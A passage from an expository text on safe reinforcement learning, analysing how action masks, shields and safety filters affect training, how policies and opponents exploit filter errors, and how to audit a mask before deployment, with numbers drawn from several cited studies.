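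The bound shrinks exponentially in K, and the abstract of the journal version by Zabounidis and colleagues describes the decay as exponential in the number of updates. That holds only if each update adds a similar amount to K. But each addition is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, which also falls. If all states had the same features, K would grow only logarithmically with the number of updates, and the bound would shrink roughly in inverse proportion to that number. The action still becomes very rare, but more slowly than it would under exponential decay.

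A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading probability across actions. It guarantees a minimum action probability of exp(−r/(β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward, β the size of the bonus and γ the discount factor. With the values used for the largest network, β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, and a largest reward of 1, this minimum is e^(−500,000), which is too small to offer any protection. In addition, the bonus directly affects the policy only in states the agent visits.

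Zabounidis and colleagues tested the explanation on two games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, of which only 5 to 8 are valid in a typical state. Its "descend" action requires a ladder and at least eight monsters killed on the current floor. The MiniHack corridor task has 11 actions, and the agent must open doors to reach a staircase. They trained three kinds of network, with four runs per setting.

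Without a mask, the probability of descending at a valid place in Craftax fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With an oracle mask, it stayed above about 50%. The probability of opening a door in the corridor fell from 9% to below 0.1%.

However, the agents recovered. After a billion frames of Craftax, the best unmasked network reached a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 with the mask. The delay was more noticeable in the corridor, where the same network mastered the task after 84% of the training frames without a mask and after 63% with one.

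This mechanism also applies when a mask is wrong in only some states. If the mask permits an action where it is impossible, the agent wastes attempts on it, and the resulting updates can suppress the action in states where it works.

### What happened when the oracle mask was gone

A mask prevents this suppression, but it also removes the network's need to learn when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's features in states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't. Under an oracle mask, the correlation between the two stayed at about 0.8 or higher. In early training, the masked agent's own scores gave "descend" a probability of 30% to 50% in places where descending was impossible, which the mask hid by setting the probability to zero.

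Their solution, feasibility classification, adds a small output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid. The training labels come from the oracle mask. When the oracle is no longer available, the program allows every action whose predicted probability of being valid exceeds 0.5. The table gives the Craftax results. In each cell with two figures, the first is the return with true masks and the second the return without them:

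| Training | Simple network | Recurrent network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Oracle mask only | 30.4, −0.9 | 38.3, −0.9 | 45.6, −0.9 |
| Oracle mask and classifier, standard weighting | 24.6, 13.7 | 39.2, 27.5 | 45.0, 21.2 |
| Oracle mask and classifier, KL weighting | 28.7, 28.6 | 38.1, 36.4 | 48.8, 43.2 |

A return of −0.9 corresponds to an agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing. Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each lost point of health but gives no penalty for invalid actions, which do nothing.

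Zabounidis and colleagues don't specify what replaced the oracle mask in that row. They list the figures under predicted masks but attribute the collapse to the agent having no classifier. If the agent ran with no mask at all, the result shows how heavily it depended on one. If the program applied the output of an untrained classifier, the mask was close to random and would have ruined any policy. Huang and Ontañón's agents certainly ran without their mask, and they kept 43% to 84% of their return.

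In either case, the comparison is between an agent with a trained classifier and an agent without one, so it doesn't show that the classifier has to be trained together with the policy. A useful control would give the agent from the second row a classifier trained separately afterwards.

### Why 99% accuracy was not enough

With the hybrid network, the best agent fell 11%, from 48.8 with true masks to 43.2 with predicted ones. The 2% loss in the paper's summary compares 43.2 with the unmasked agent's 43.9, which is relevant to deciding whether to use a mask in training at all. The 11% loss is the relevant figure for someone who already has a masked policy and must replace its oracle with a predictor. That loss varied, however. It was below 1% for the simple network, 4% for the recurrent one, and within 5% in a separate set of runs with the hybrid network.

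The predictor was about 99% accurate, but so few actions are valid that a predictor that blocked everything would be right 81% to 88% of the time. The program also makes 43 predictions at every step, so if errors were independent, 35% of steps would contain at least one error.

Most of those errors are harmless because they concern actions the agent wouldn't have chosen, but others are very harmful. Suppose that the agent can descend a ladder in only one state in a thousand. A predictor that always blocks "descend" is right about that action 99.9% of the time, but the agent can never leave the first floor. If the predictor wrongly blocked a step to the left equally often, the agent could usually walk around. Waiting at the ladder doesn't help, since the predictor tends to repeat its mistake as long as the state looks the same.

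The KL weighting uses this difference. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each action, the training program subtracts the log-probability under the predicted mask from the log-probability under the true mask, then multiplies the difference by the policy's probability of taking the action. The result determines how much the classifier learns from that example. If the policy would take one valid action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, wrongly blocking the first gets about nine times the weight of wrongly blocking the second. To keep the weights finite, the program gives blocked actions a logit of −20 in this calculation instead of minus infinity.

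The standard weighting, by contrast, concentrates on hard predictions, regardless of how much the action matters to the policy. With the hybrid network, it led to a return of 21.2 under predicted masks, half the return with the KL weighting.

For the hybrid network, the classifier also raised the return under true masks from 45.6 to 48.8, which Zabounidis and colleagues attribute to better features. The other two networks showed no such gain, so the effect may be specific to the hybrid network.

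The classifier learns from the training mask, so it can't correct that mask's errors. If the oracle wrongly blocks "descend" at some ladders, the action is labeled invalid there, and a perfectly trained classifier will reproduce the false block. Its measured accuracy will be high because the test uses the same labels.

### Removing a filter gradually

Carr and colleagues tested what happens when a shield disappears during training. They shielded an agent for the first 1,000 episodes in their six grid tasks. Then they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that declined gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of safety violations:

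| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The count was low during the gradual switch-off partly because the shield was still preventing violations much of the time. But the agent evidently learned to avoid most of the actions the shield had blocked.

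This looks like the opposite of the collapse in Craftax, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was gone, while the Craftax policies did not. In several of the shielded tasks, a forbidden action could lead to a penalty of 1,000, which gave the agents a clear signal, whereas an invalid action in Craftax brings no penalty. Carr and colleagues' agents also had a list of the states they might be in, which made dangerous situations easier to recognise. The Craftax mask blocks more than 80% of the actions in a typical state, while in at least one of the grid tasks the shield often blocked nothing.

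An experiment with fixed policies suggests that the signal is especially important. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure eight. Their safety filter predicted the flight 20 steps ahead and changed the motor commands as little as possible. During training, the agent paid a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. They then tested the finished policies with and without the filter. The highest possible return is 250:

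| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the filter to fly and lost almost all of its return without it. With a penalty of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return. Every policy violated the constraints without the filter, though less often with larger penalties, so a good return without the filter is no reason to remove it.

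When the filter is wrong, classifier labels and correction penalties teach the agent to repeat its false blocks. Gradually switching the filter off lets the agent try the blocked actions and see what happens, which can correct a false block. Some of those actions will be dangerous, so this method belongs in a simulator or in tasks where a violation is, as Carr and colleagues put it, "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

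### When many proposals become one action

A projection filter, like the one on the quadrotor, maps each proposed action to the nearest safe one. The agent receives a result for every proposal, but the result comes from the safe action, so the agent may learn little about the one it proposed.

Suppose a filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to 2 metres per second but does not restrict its sideways speed. The filter changes the proposals (3, 1), (5, 1) and (50, 1) to (2, 1), so all three lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the best forward speed is 1.5, an agent that proposes 5 cannot find it by small steps, because lowering the proposal to 4.9 does not change the executed action.

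The effect on learning depends on where the program places the filter. Many algorithms train a critic, a second network that estimates an action's return, and then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

- The filter can be part of the environment. The critic then evaluates the agent's proposals. A perfect critic gives 3, 5 and 50 the same value, so its slope in the forward direction is zero.
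- The filter can be part of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and it can tell correctly that slowing down from 2 would help. But to update the policy, the program multiplies the critic's slope by the derivative of the filter, which is 0 in the forward direction and 1 sideways. A slope of (−1, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5). In a corner where limits apply in both directions, nothing is left.

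Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. For algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and whose critic estimates only the value of states, every update is identical too. For deterministic policies, a filter in the policy always makes the slope exactly zero, while a filter in the environment does so only if the critic is perfect, so a real critic's errors can leave enough slope to learn from.

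They tested both placements of the filter, in the environment and in the policy, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy management and a navigation task, with seven training runs each. With a deterministic policy and no remedy, placing the filter in the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where placing it in the policy was slightly better. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to learn at all.

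The usual remedy is again a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action, so that proposing 5 becomes worse than proposing 3. If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward is not enough, because the derivative of the filter still cancels the slope. Markgraf and colleagues therefore trained a second critic that predicts future penalties directly from the proposals. They also tested adding the distance to the policy's training loss, which is simpler but can only bring proposals to the edge of the safe set, while the second critic can bring them inside.

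With the better of these two remedies, the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. These results use the best of four penalty weights for each method, so a designer who can't try several may get worse results. For most projects, the filter in the environment with a moderate penalty is the sensible starting point, since it works with any standard algorithm.

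All these experiments used filters that Markgraf and colleagues treated as correct. If the filter were wrong and the robot could safely approach the wall at 3 metres per second, the penalty would push it away from a safe and useful speed. In the navigation task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, penalties slightly lowered the return of the randomised policy even though the filter was correct.

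Projection has one advantage over masking for finding false blocks, which is that the agent can still propose a blocked action. If the log contains both the proposed and executed actions, a reviewer can see where the filter repeatedly changes the policy's proposals and test those cases. The log alone doesn't show whether the proposed action was better, since aliasing can leave a proposal far outside the safe set even when the action has no advantage.

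## How a policy or an opponent exploits mask errors

A delivery robot can take a safe route or a shortcut. The mask allows both, but the shortcut ends in a crash with probability 0.05, so it is a false permit. A robot that moves at random takes the shortcut in one episode in five, while a robot trained to be fast takes it every time:

| Policy | Episodes with the shortcut | Crashes per episode | At least one crash in 100 episodes |
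|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 1% | 63% |
| Rewarded for speed | 100% | 5% | 99.4% |

The mask has the same error in both rows. Training makes the error matter more because it shifts the policy toward the actions that earn the most reward, and dangerous actions are often fast or use few resources.

### When training favours a false permit

The robot learns to take the shortcut only if the reward doesn't penalise the crash enough. Suppose the safe route earns R, the shortcut earns b more, and a crash forfeits the whole reward and adds a penalty c. The shortcut is better on average if

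0.95 × (R + b) − 0.05 × c > R,

which simplifies to c < 19b − R. With R = 10 and b = 1, the shortcut remains the better choice for any penalty below 9. If the time saved were worth only 0.5, the lost reward would be enough to deter the robot without any penalty.

A penalty of any size also has no effect unless crashes happen during training. If the robot trains in a simulator built from the same faulty model as the mask, the shortcut never causes a crash there.

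A policy can also learn to reach errors that random actions almost never find. If a false permit lies at the end of ten specific moves, with four options each time, a random policy gets there about once in a million attempts. A policy that is rewarded a little for each correct move can learn the whole sequence, so an audit should include samples from the trained policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem more generally, defining a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. With R = 10, b = 1 and a crash penalty of 10, a model that omits the crash puts the shortcut ahead by 11 to 10, but in reality the shortcut earns 9.95 on average. The paper proves that if policies may change over time, any model that fails to reproduce the real ranking exactly will reverse at least one pair, unless every policy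 earns the same in the model or in reality. Similar results hold for other large sets of policies, and restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't always prevent exploitation. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of exploitation cannot occur.

The theorem doesn't show that the reversed pair matters in practice or that training will find it. It also doesn't cover the simplest failure of a mask. With no crash penalty, the shortcut earns 10.45 in reality, still more than the safe route. The shortcut then ranks higher in both the model and the environment, so the ranking isn't reversed, but the robot crashes in one episode in twenty.

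### A reward with no safety term

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of the task reward because, when a single policy has to learn both safety and the task, an update that improves one can undo progress on the other. A safety critic estimates the worst violation that will follow an action, and a separate filter network learns to make each proposed action safe while changing it as little as possible. The task policy trains through this filter on the task reward alone. The researchers use a theorem by Oh and colleagues to show that this separation need not reduce the return if the filter is perfect, but they state that the result is not a guarantee for their learned filter.

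Their simplest test shows how much depends on the filter. An object on a line must stay within 1 unit of the centre, and it can speed up or brake at a rate of at most 1. The reward is highest 2 units from the centre, outside the safe region. The table covers runs that started where safety was possible:

| Filter used in training | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact optimal controller, for comparison) | −219.4 | 100% |
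| Learned filter, full safety weight | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, half the safety weight | −220.5 | 99.99% |
| Learned filter, a quarter of the safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Barrier filter that ignores the braking limit | −187.5 | 0% |

The last filter treats the object as if it could change speed instantly. With the setting used here, it allows speeds up to three times the distance to the boundary. At a distance of 0.5, the object can therefore move at a speed of 1.5, from which it needs 1.125 units to stop. A stricter setting, which limits speed to half the distance, kept 99.95% of runs safe but lowered the return to −241.4.

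The filter with a quarter of the safety weight fails for a different reason. The filter network learns by minimising the size of its correction plus the safety weight times the predicted violation. If the weight is too low, a small violation adds less to this sum than the correction that would prevent it. The table also shows that this failure can appear suddenly, since the filter with half the weight was still almost perfectly safe.

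The last two rows come close to a documented case of a policy exploiting a faulty filter. The policies earned higher returns than the best safe policy could, and almost every run left the safe region. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the same faulty filters with a policy trained elsewhere, so it is unclear how many of the violations came from optimisation. In a second task, with a simulated car, cutting the safety weight to a quarter lowered the share of safe runs only to 95% and didn't raise the return.

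Optimisation doesn't always find an exploitable error. When Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it, 99.98% of runs on the line and all runs with the car stayed safe. The critic's training data made a larger difference. In the full method, a backup policy trained only for safety sometimes takes control, which gives the critic examples of the backup policy's actions. Without those examples, the share of safe runs on the line fell to 84% on average and varied widely between training runs.

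The method also worked on a simulated humanoid robot walking near areas reserved for people. It stayed out of those areas in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The robot entered the areas in about two runs, which was avoidable because it started at rest outside them and could have stood still. A much simpler barrier filter reached 99.71% with almost the same return.

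### Errors in a learned safety critic

There are few documented cases of a policy learning to exploit a safety critic that serves as a hard filter, but one reason to expect them is statistical. Suppose ten fast actions each carry a 5% risk of a crash, the filter's limit is 2%, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each action has about a 7% chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is 50%, and a policy that has learned to prefer fast actions can take whichever one passes.

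Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured a similar effect in critics that estimate the future cost of safety violations. These critics guide training but do not block actions. When a policy has exceeded its cost limit, training moves it towards actions with low estimated costs, which favours actions whose costs the critic has underestimated. They compared the estimates of two standard methods with the average cost over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low in several environments. The policies chose actions with high rewards whose underestimated costs made them look safe. Their remedy stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost near them.

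In a learned filter, the fallback can also exploit the critic's errors, because it takes the action the critic rates as safest. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, studied filters that learn from camera images to predict what will happen next. In one illustration, a car drives into a dangerous region missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. To address this, they train several prediction networks and treat an action as unsafe if the predictions disagree too much.

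They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Learned filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Learned filter with disagreement check | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The plain filter overrated unfamiliar actions and then proposed some of them itself. The task policy had trained without any filter, so these failures show that the critic made errors but not that a policy learned to exploit them.

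The critic's training data help explain such errors. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic learned alongside a safety policy is trained mostly on that policy's cautious actions. In use, it has to assess a task policy's actions, such as dragging a bag along a table, which were rare or absent in its training data.

Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal every error, because they can all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. The networks had not trained on such a zone, but their disagreement stayed low there, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. It can respond only after an error appears, but in this test it responded early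 enough to avoid the obstacle.

An older approach makes the critic pessimistic everywhere. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Seo and colleagues adapted two general methods for conservative training to the block task, but the arm failed in 33% and 41% of runs, no better than with the plain filter.

The consequences also depend on which part of the model is wrong. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that searches for good action sequences in a small simulated workspace. Errors in the estimated distance to obstacles and boundaries made the planner too cautious. When the distances were exact but its motion model had an 80% speed error, the planner violated each constraint several times. The test covered only one environment with five random seeds, but it suggests checking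 the motion model first when an optimiser will rely on it.

### Opponents who take advantage of a filter

An opponent can exploit an overly cautious filter, even one that never allows an unsafe action. Suppose a robot must cross a field 3 metres wide to win, and its filter keeps it at least 1.6 metres from the opponent. An opponent standing in the middle is only 1.5 metres from each edge, so the robot can't pass on either side. If 1.2 metres would be safe, the robot loses only because the filter's margin is too large.

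Predictable corrections cause a similar problem. Suppose an attacker runs left or right and a defender guards one side. The attacker scores 1 for getting past and −1 for being stopped. Choosing each side half the time guarantees the attacker an average of 0, which is the value of this game. If a filter changes 40% of the attacker's right moves into left moves, the attacker goes left 70% of the time, and a defender who always guards the left holds the attacker to an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

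Exploitability measures this loss as the value of the game minus the policy's average score against the opponent that does best against it. The filtered attacker's exploitability is 0.4.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies exploitability in a game between two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot moving faster towards the other is at fault for a collision.

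A perfect filter need not make a policy exploitable. Suppose two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, so neither player can gain by changing policy. The filtered policies are then also in equilibrium in the original game, provided both players must act safely. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could propose that policy's actions in the filtered game. A perfect filter would leave those actions unchanged, so the player would gain there too, which contradicts the equilibrium.

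The proof fails if the filter has false blocks, because the filter may change the actions that would have produced the gain. With false permits, the filtered actions may be unsafe. Wu and colleagues leave open how exploitable a policy can become when the filter is approximately right.

The theorem also doesn't cover opponents who play unsafely. A perfect filter still keeps its own robot safe against them, because it must account for every action the opponent could take. But an opponent willing to risk a fall or a collision may have winning moves that no safe player has, and the equilibrium gives no guarantee against them.

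In the experiments, Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to cause violations. They then trained the playing policy with this filter in place and kept it there for the games. The eight baselines were four methods that train one policy for both safety and winning, each tested with and without the same filter added after training. Of the four methods, early termination ends a training episode at the first violation, the penalty method subtracts reward for each violation, and the other two enforce a limit on violations in different ways.

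Each pairing of methods played 3,900 simulated games, so each method played 31,200 games against the other eight. The figures are averages over five training runs:

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, with filter | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through the filter | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 90.0% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
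| Penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Limit enforced at each update | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Limit enforced by an adjustable penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter afterwards made every baseline safer but changed its win rate by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, it reduced the win rate of early termination from 68% to 46%. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing actions that it has to correct, and the corrections disrupt their play.

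Exploitability was estimated by finding the strongest opponent for each policy among all the trained policies. Against the policy trained through the filter, that opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11% of games, compared with 54% to 75% for the baselines. The opponents included unfiltered policies that often broke the rules, so the result is some evidence of strength against reckless play. But these are minimum estimates, because no opponent trained specifically to beat the finished policy. The filter was also imperfect, since the robot using it broke a safety rule in 10% of games.

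A real robot then played ten trials in each role against a person. The policy trained through the filter reached the line in seven trials as attacker and held the person off in seven as defender, with three safety violations in total. Early termination, the best of the four unfiltered baselines, succeeded in five trials as attacker and six as defender. With so few trials, those differences could be due to chance.

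An opponent can take advantage of a policy's caution, as one of the other baselines shows. As defender, the policy with a limit enforced at each update never broke a safety rule, but it never stopped the person. It crossed the field passively, and the person's peak speed averaged 1.3 metres per second, compared with 2.4 against the policy trained through the filter.

### Protection against falsified observations

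An opponent who can falsify a system's observations can give its filter a wrong estimate of the state. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) protects against this by assuming a limit on how far each observation can differ from the true one. At every step, its filter calculates a range of states that must contain the true state if the limit holds. The range accounts for every possible observation within the limit and for the ordinary error of the network that estimates the state. The filter passes a proposed action only if the action is safe from every state in the range, whatever disturbance occurs next.

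Suppose an aircraft on a runway appears to be 8 metres to the right of the centre line, and the runway's edge is at 10 metres. If the aircraft's true position could be anywhere from 7 to 9.5 metres, the filter accepts the proposed steering only if it would be safe even from 9.5 metres. Otherwise, the filter chooses the steering with the best worst-case outcome over that range.

Sometimes no steering command is safe from every state in the range, because some of those states are already too close to the edge. The proof still guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway if it started from a safe state and steering in one direction helps in all the risky states. The guarantee fails if the range includes positions near both edges, because no single direction helps in all of them. The system has to check for this while it runs, since the width of the range depends on the observation.

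In a simulation of a taxiing aircraft that estimated its position from camera images, falsified observations led the aircraft off the runway without the filter but not with it. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 paths consistent with the observations in the filtered run. All of them stayed on the runway, even where part of the calculated range of possible states lay outside the safe region. These samples test that range in one scenario, not 100,000 different attempts to mislead the filter. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute.

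A second test used a vehicle that located itself by its distance from four landmarks. An ordinary filter that treated the estimated position as exact did not keep the vehicle inside the safe region. The new filter did in every run shown, 20 for each arrangement of landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along a diagonal, small changes in the measurements caused larger position errors, and the new filter steered the vehicle farther from the boundary.

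In a third test, with a simple system moving along a line, the filter was less cautious than two existing filters that allow for measurement errors. It let the system approach the boundary where observations were reliable but kept it back from the one where they were not. A third existing filter was less cautious but broke the safety limit. Rober and colleagues show how the added caution changes the paths but don't measure how much it reduces task performance.

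The proof covers systems with one control input, or systems that separate into parts with one input each. The advance safety calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The designer has to choose the limit on falsification. A larger limit protects against more falsification but makes the filter intervene earlier. If an opponent can exceed the limit, the true state may lie outside the calculated range, and the guarantee no longer applies.

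## Checking a mask before it is used

A mask can fail because it implements the wrong requirement, because its code has a bug, or because its model doesn't match the real system. No single test finds all of these faults, so an audit needs several steps:

| Step | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the requirement separately from the mask's code | where the code departs from the requirement | that the requirement is the right one |
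| 2. Prove the mask against its model | that no allowed action leads to harm in the model | that the model matches the real system |
| 3. Compare the model with recorded transitions | outcomes that the model leaves out | outcomes that nobody has recorded |
| 4. Sample decisions for both kinds of error | a limit on how often errors occur | errors in states that the sample rarely includes |
| 5. Have people review explained decisions | missing conditions and unreasonable blocks | errors that look reasonable to the reviewers |

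### Step 1: write the requirement separately

For the delivery drone, the requirement could be that no gust can push it into the building and that it can still deliver its package. The document should include example decisions, some allowed and some blocked, and someone should work out the expected answers without running the mask. If the answers come from the mask, the test only shows that the code still does what it did before.

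This independence is easy to lose when software writes the model. In the grid worlds of Pranger and Könighofer, a single command translates the designer's description of the environment into a model, and their library TempestPy computes the shield from that model. The user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. Automatic translation prevents the mistakes people make when translating the environment by hand and removes the need for a function that converts the agent's observations into the model's states.

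The simulator and the shield share one description, so testing in the simulator can't reveal errors in that description. In one of these worlds, the agent slips with probability 0.1 on each slippery tile. If the probability on a real floor is 0.2, both the simulator and the shield contain the wrong number, and the tests won't show it. Such tests can still catch a bug in the translation. If the generated model left out the slips, the simulated agent would slip in ways missing from the shield's model. But the tester would miss even that bug if the expected answers also came from the generated model. The generated models are readable, with named regions and explicit probabilities, so an auditor can and should compare them with the separate requirement.

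A written requirement also settles disagreements between two versions of a mask. *GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a company's engine that restricts a language model to valid database queries that the user has permission to run. The engine stores parts of its masks for reuse, and random tests found disagreements between a new version of this store and the old one. The old version was wrong because it had sometimes offered names from one database in a query for another, although the disagreements had looked like a bug in the new code.

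Masks cannot enforce every requirement. Arjmandi's engine can restrict a user to certain tables, but the paper proves that this type of mask cannot enforce rules about individual columns. A second program therefore checks those rules once the query is complete. Writing the requirement first reveals such gaps before anyone assumes the mask covers them.

### Step 2: prove the mask against its model

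The proof requires every state that the system can reach to have an allowed action, and every possible outcome of an allowed action to stay in the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can still avoid harm. If the system starts in that region, it is still there after the first step, and therefore after every later one.

In the drone's grid, the mask allows 15 moves with two possible outcomes each, so the auditor has 30 outcomes to check. Checking them is simpler than computing the mask, so a short separate program can do it, and that program is less likely to repeat a bug in the original program.

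A fallback can make the first condition look true when it isn't. TempestPy never returns an empty mask, because if every action exceeds the risk limit, it allows the least risky ones. In cell 4A, flying east always ends in the building, while flying north does so only in a gust, so TempestPy would allow north. A test for empty masks alone would miss this. The auditor needs to examine the computed risks and list every state in which the fallback applies.

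The two conditions also do not rule out false blocks. A mask that only lets the drone fly north satisfies both, although it blocks six safe moves. To rule out false blocks, the auditor must also show that every blocked move can end outside the winning region and that the region is as large as possible. To show the second for the drone, the auditor must confirm that the wind can force a crash from each of the three dangerous cells.

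All of this concerns the mask as a mathematical object, but the program that runs may differ from it. To address this, Arjmandi's tests compare the fast mask program with a slower, simpler one that tries each token.

### Step 3: compare the model with recorded transitions

Conformance testing checks whether the real system behaves as the model allows. For each recorded transition (a state, an action and the next state), the auditor checks whether the model lists that next state as a possible outcome. One reliable record of the drone flying north from 2A and arriving in 3B refutes a model without wind.

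This check can find gusts that the mask doesn't account for, and it costs much less than a crash. If gusts affect 5% of moves, 59 recorded moves have a 95% chance of including at least one affected by a gust. The drone can make those moves over an open field, where a gust does no harm, as long as the wind there resembles the wind near the building.

The comparison can also point to outcomes that the model lists but that never appear in the records, which may be causing false blocks. This evidence is weaker because the 95% upper bound on the probability of a gust is still 0.3% after 1,000 moves without one. If the model also gives probabilities, the auditor should check them against the recorded frequencies.

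Several things can make a model look better than it is:

- The records may be too coarse. If the log gives only the drone's cell, a gust that moves it half a cell is invisible, so the log should keep the raw sensor readings.
- The function that converts readings into model states may be wrong, which can hide a real mismatch or create a false one.
- Records made while the mask was active contain no blocked actions. Data on those have to come from another controller, a test rig or a simulator with an independent description.

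A model built from records can also fit the system poorly, and a check run on it can then find fewer violations. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, summarised trained policies as graphs by grouping similar states. They measured how often a group kept the action the policy actually takes, which was over 83% of the time in a navigation task, 51% in a maze and 37% in a simulated insulin-dosing task. A program that checked these graphs for unsafe paths found between 5 and 11 violations per task. For the same policies, a cruder way of grouping states lowered the shares to 60%, 36% and 25%, and the program found two violations in the navigation task and none in the others.

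### Step 4: sample for both kinds of error

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 states at random and uses the environment itself, a trusted simulator or an expert to work out which actions are valid in each. The auditor then compares these with the mask and finds no false permits. By the same calculation as for the wet ledge, the 95% upper bound on the share of states with a false permit is about 0.1%, so up to about 1,000 in a million decisions could still contain one.

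The same sample can be almost useless for false blocks. A mask can wrongly block an action only where the action is valid, and some important actions are valid in very few states. The table shows the bound when the sample contains no false blocks:

| Share of states where the action is valid | Expected number among 3,000 states | 95% bound on the share of these wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 0.5% |
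| 5% | 150 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 15 | 18% |
| 0.05% | 1 or 2 | 78% or more |

The auditor therefore has to sample separately for each action. For an action that is valid in 0.5% of states, a 1% bound on the false-block rate requires 299 states where the action is valid. Finding them by random sampling would take about 60,000 states, so it is usually better to construct them, for instance by placing the agent next to a ladder. The auditor must not use the mask's output to choose the states, because states where the mask allows the action cannot contain false blocks. Checking for false permits requires enough states where each action is invalid, also chosen independently of the mask.

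Craftax has 43 actions, so checking 299 states per action takes about 13,000 states. For all 43 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each action needs 673 states, or about 29,000 in total.

Part of the sample should come from the trained policy, since training can steer a policy towards the mask's errors. Suppose a false permit occurs in one in 10,000 random states. A random sample of 3,000 states has a 74% chance of missing it. If the false permit occurs in 1% of the trained policy's decisions, a sample of 299 independent decisions has a 95% chance of including it. After retraining, the policy may visit different states, so the auditor needs a new sample.

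These calculations assume independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are strongly correlated. If 3,000 decisions come from 30 flights and the error depends on the day's weather, the auditor effectively has 30 samples, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. Taking one decision from each of many runs avoids this. The auditor also needs a fresh sample after fixing an error, because the repaired mask will pass on the cases that prompted the repair.

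### Searching where the data are thin

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so Le and colleagues combine a model checker, a program that examines a model for unsafe behaviour, with a targeted search:

1. The model checker looks for unsafe paths in the graph built from recorded runs. A separate network, the risk critic, estimates how dangerous each group of states is.
2. If the checker finds nothing, the search starts from the riskiest recorded states and runs the policy from there.
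3. Five networks trained on the records process each state the policy reaches. If they agree, the records probably cover that state well, so the search changes the state slightly towards areas where the policy's own predictions of reward are poor.
4. The search reports a violation when the critic's risk estimate exceeds a threshold.

In 100 runs per task, the search reported 94 violations in the maze and 86 in the navigation task. Le and colleagues then added a shield that hands control to a backup policy whenever the estimated risk is too high. With the shield, the model checker found no violations in either task, so an auditor who relied on it alone would have passed both systems. The search still reported 63 violations in the maze and 57 in the navigation task.

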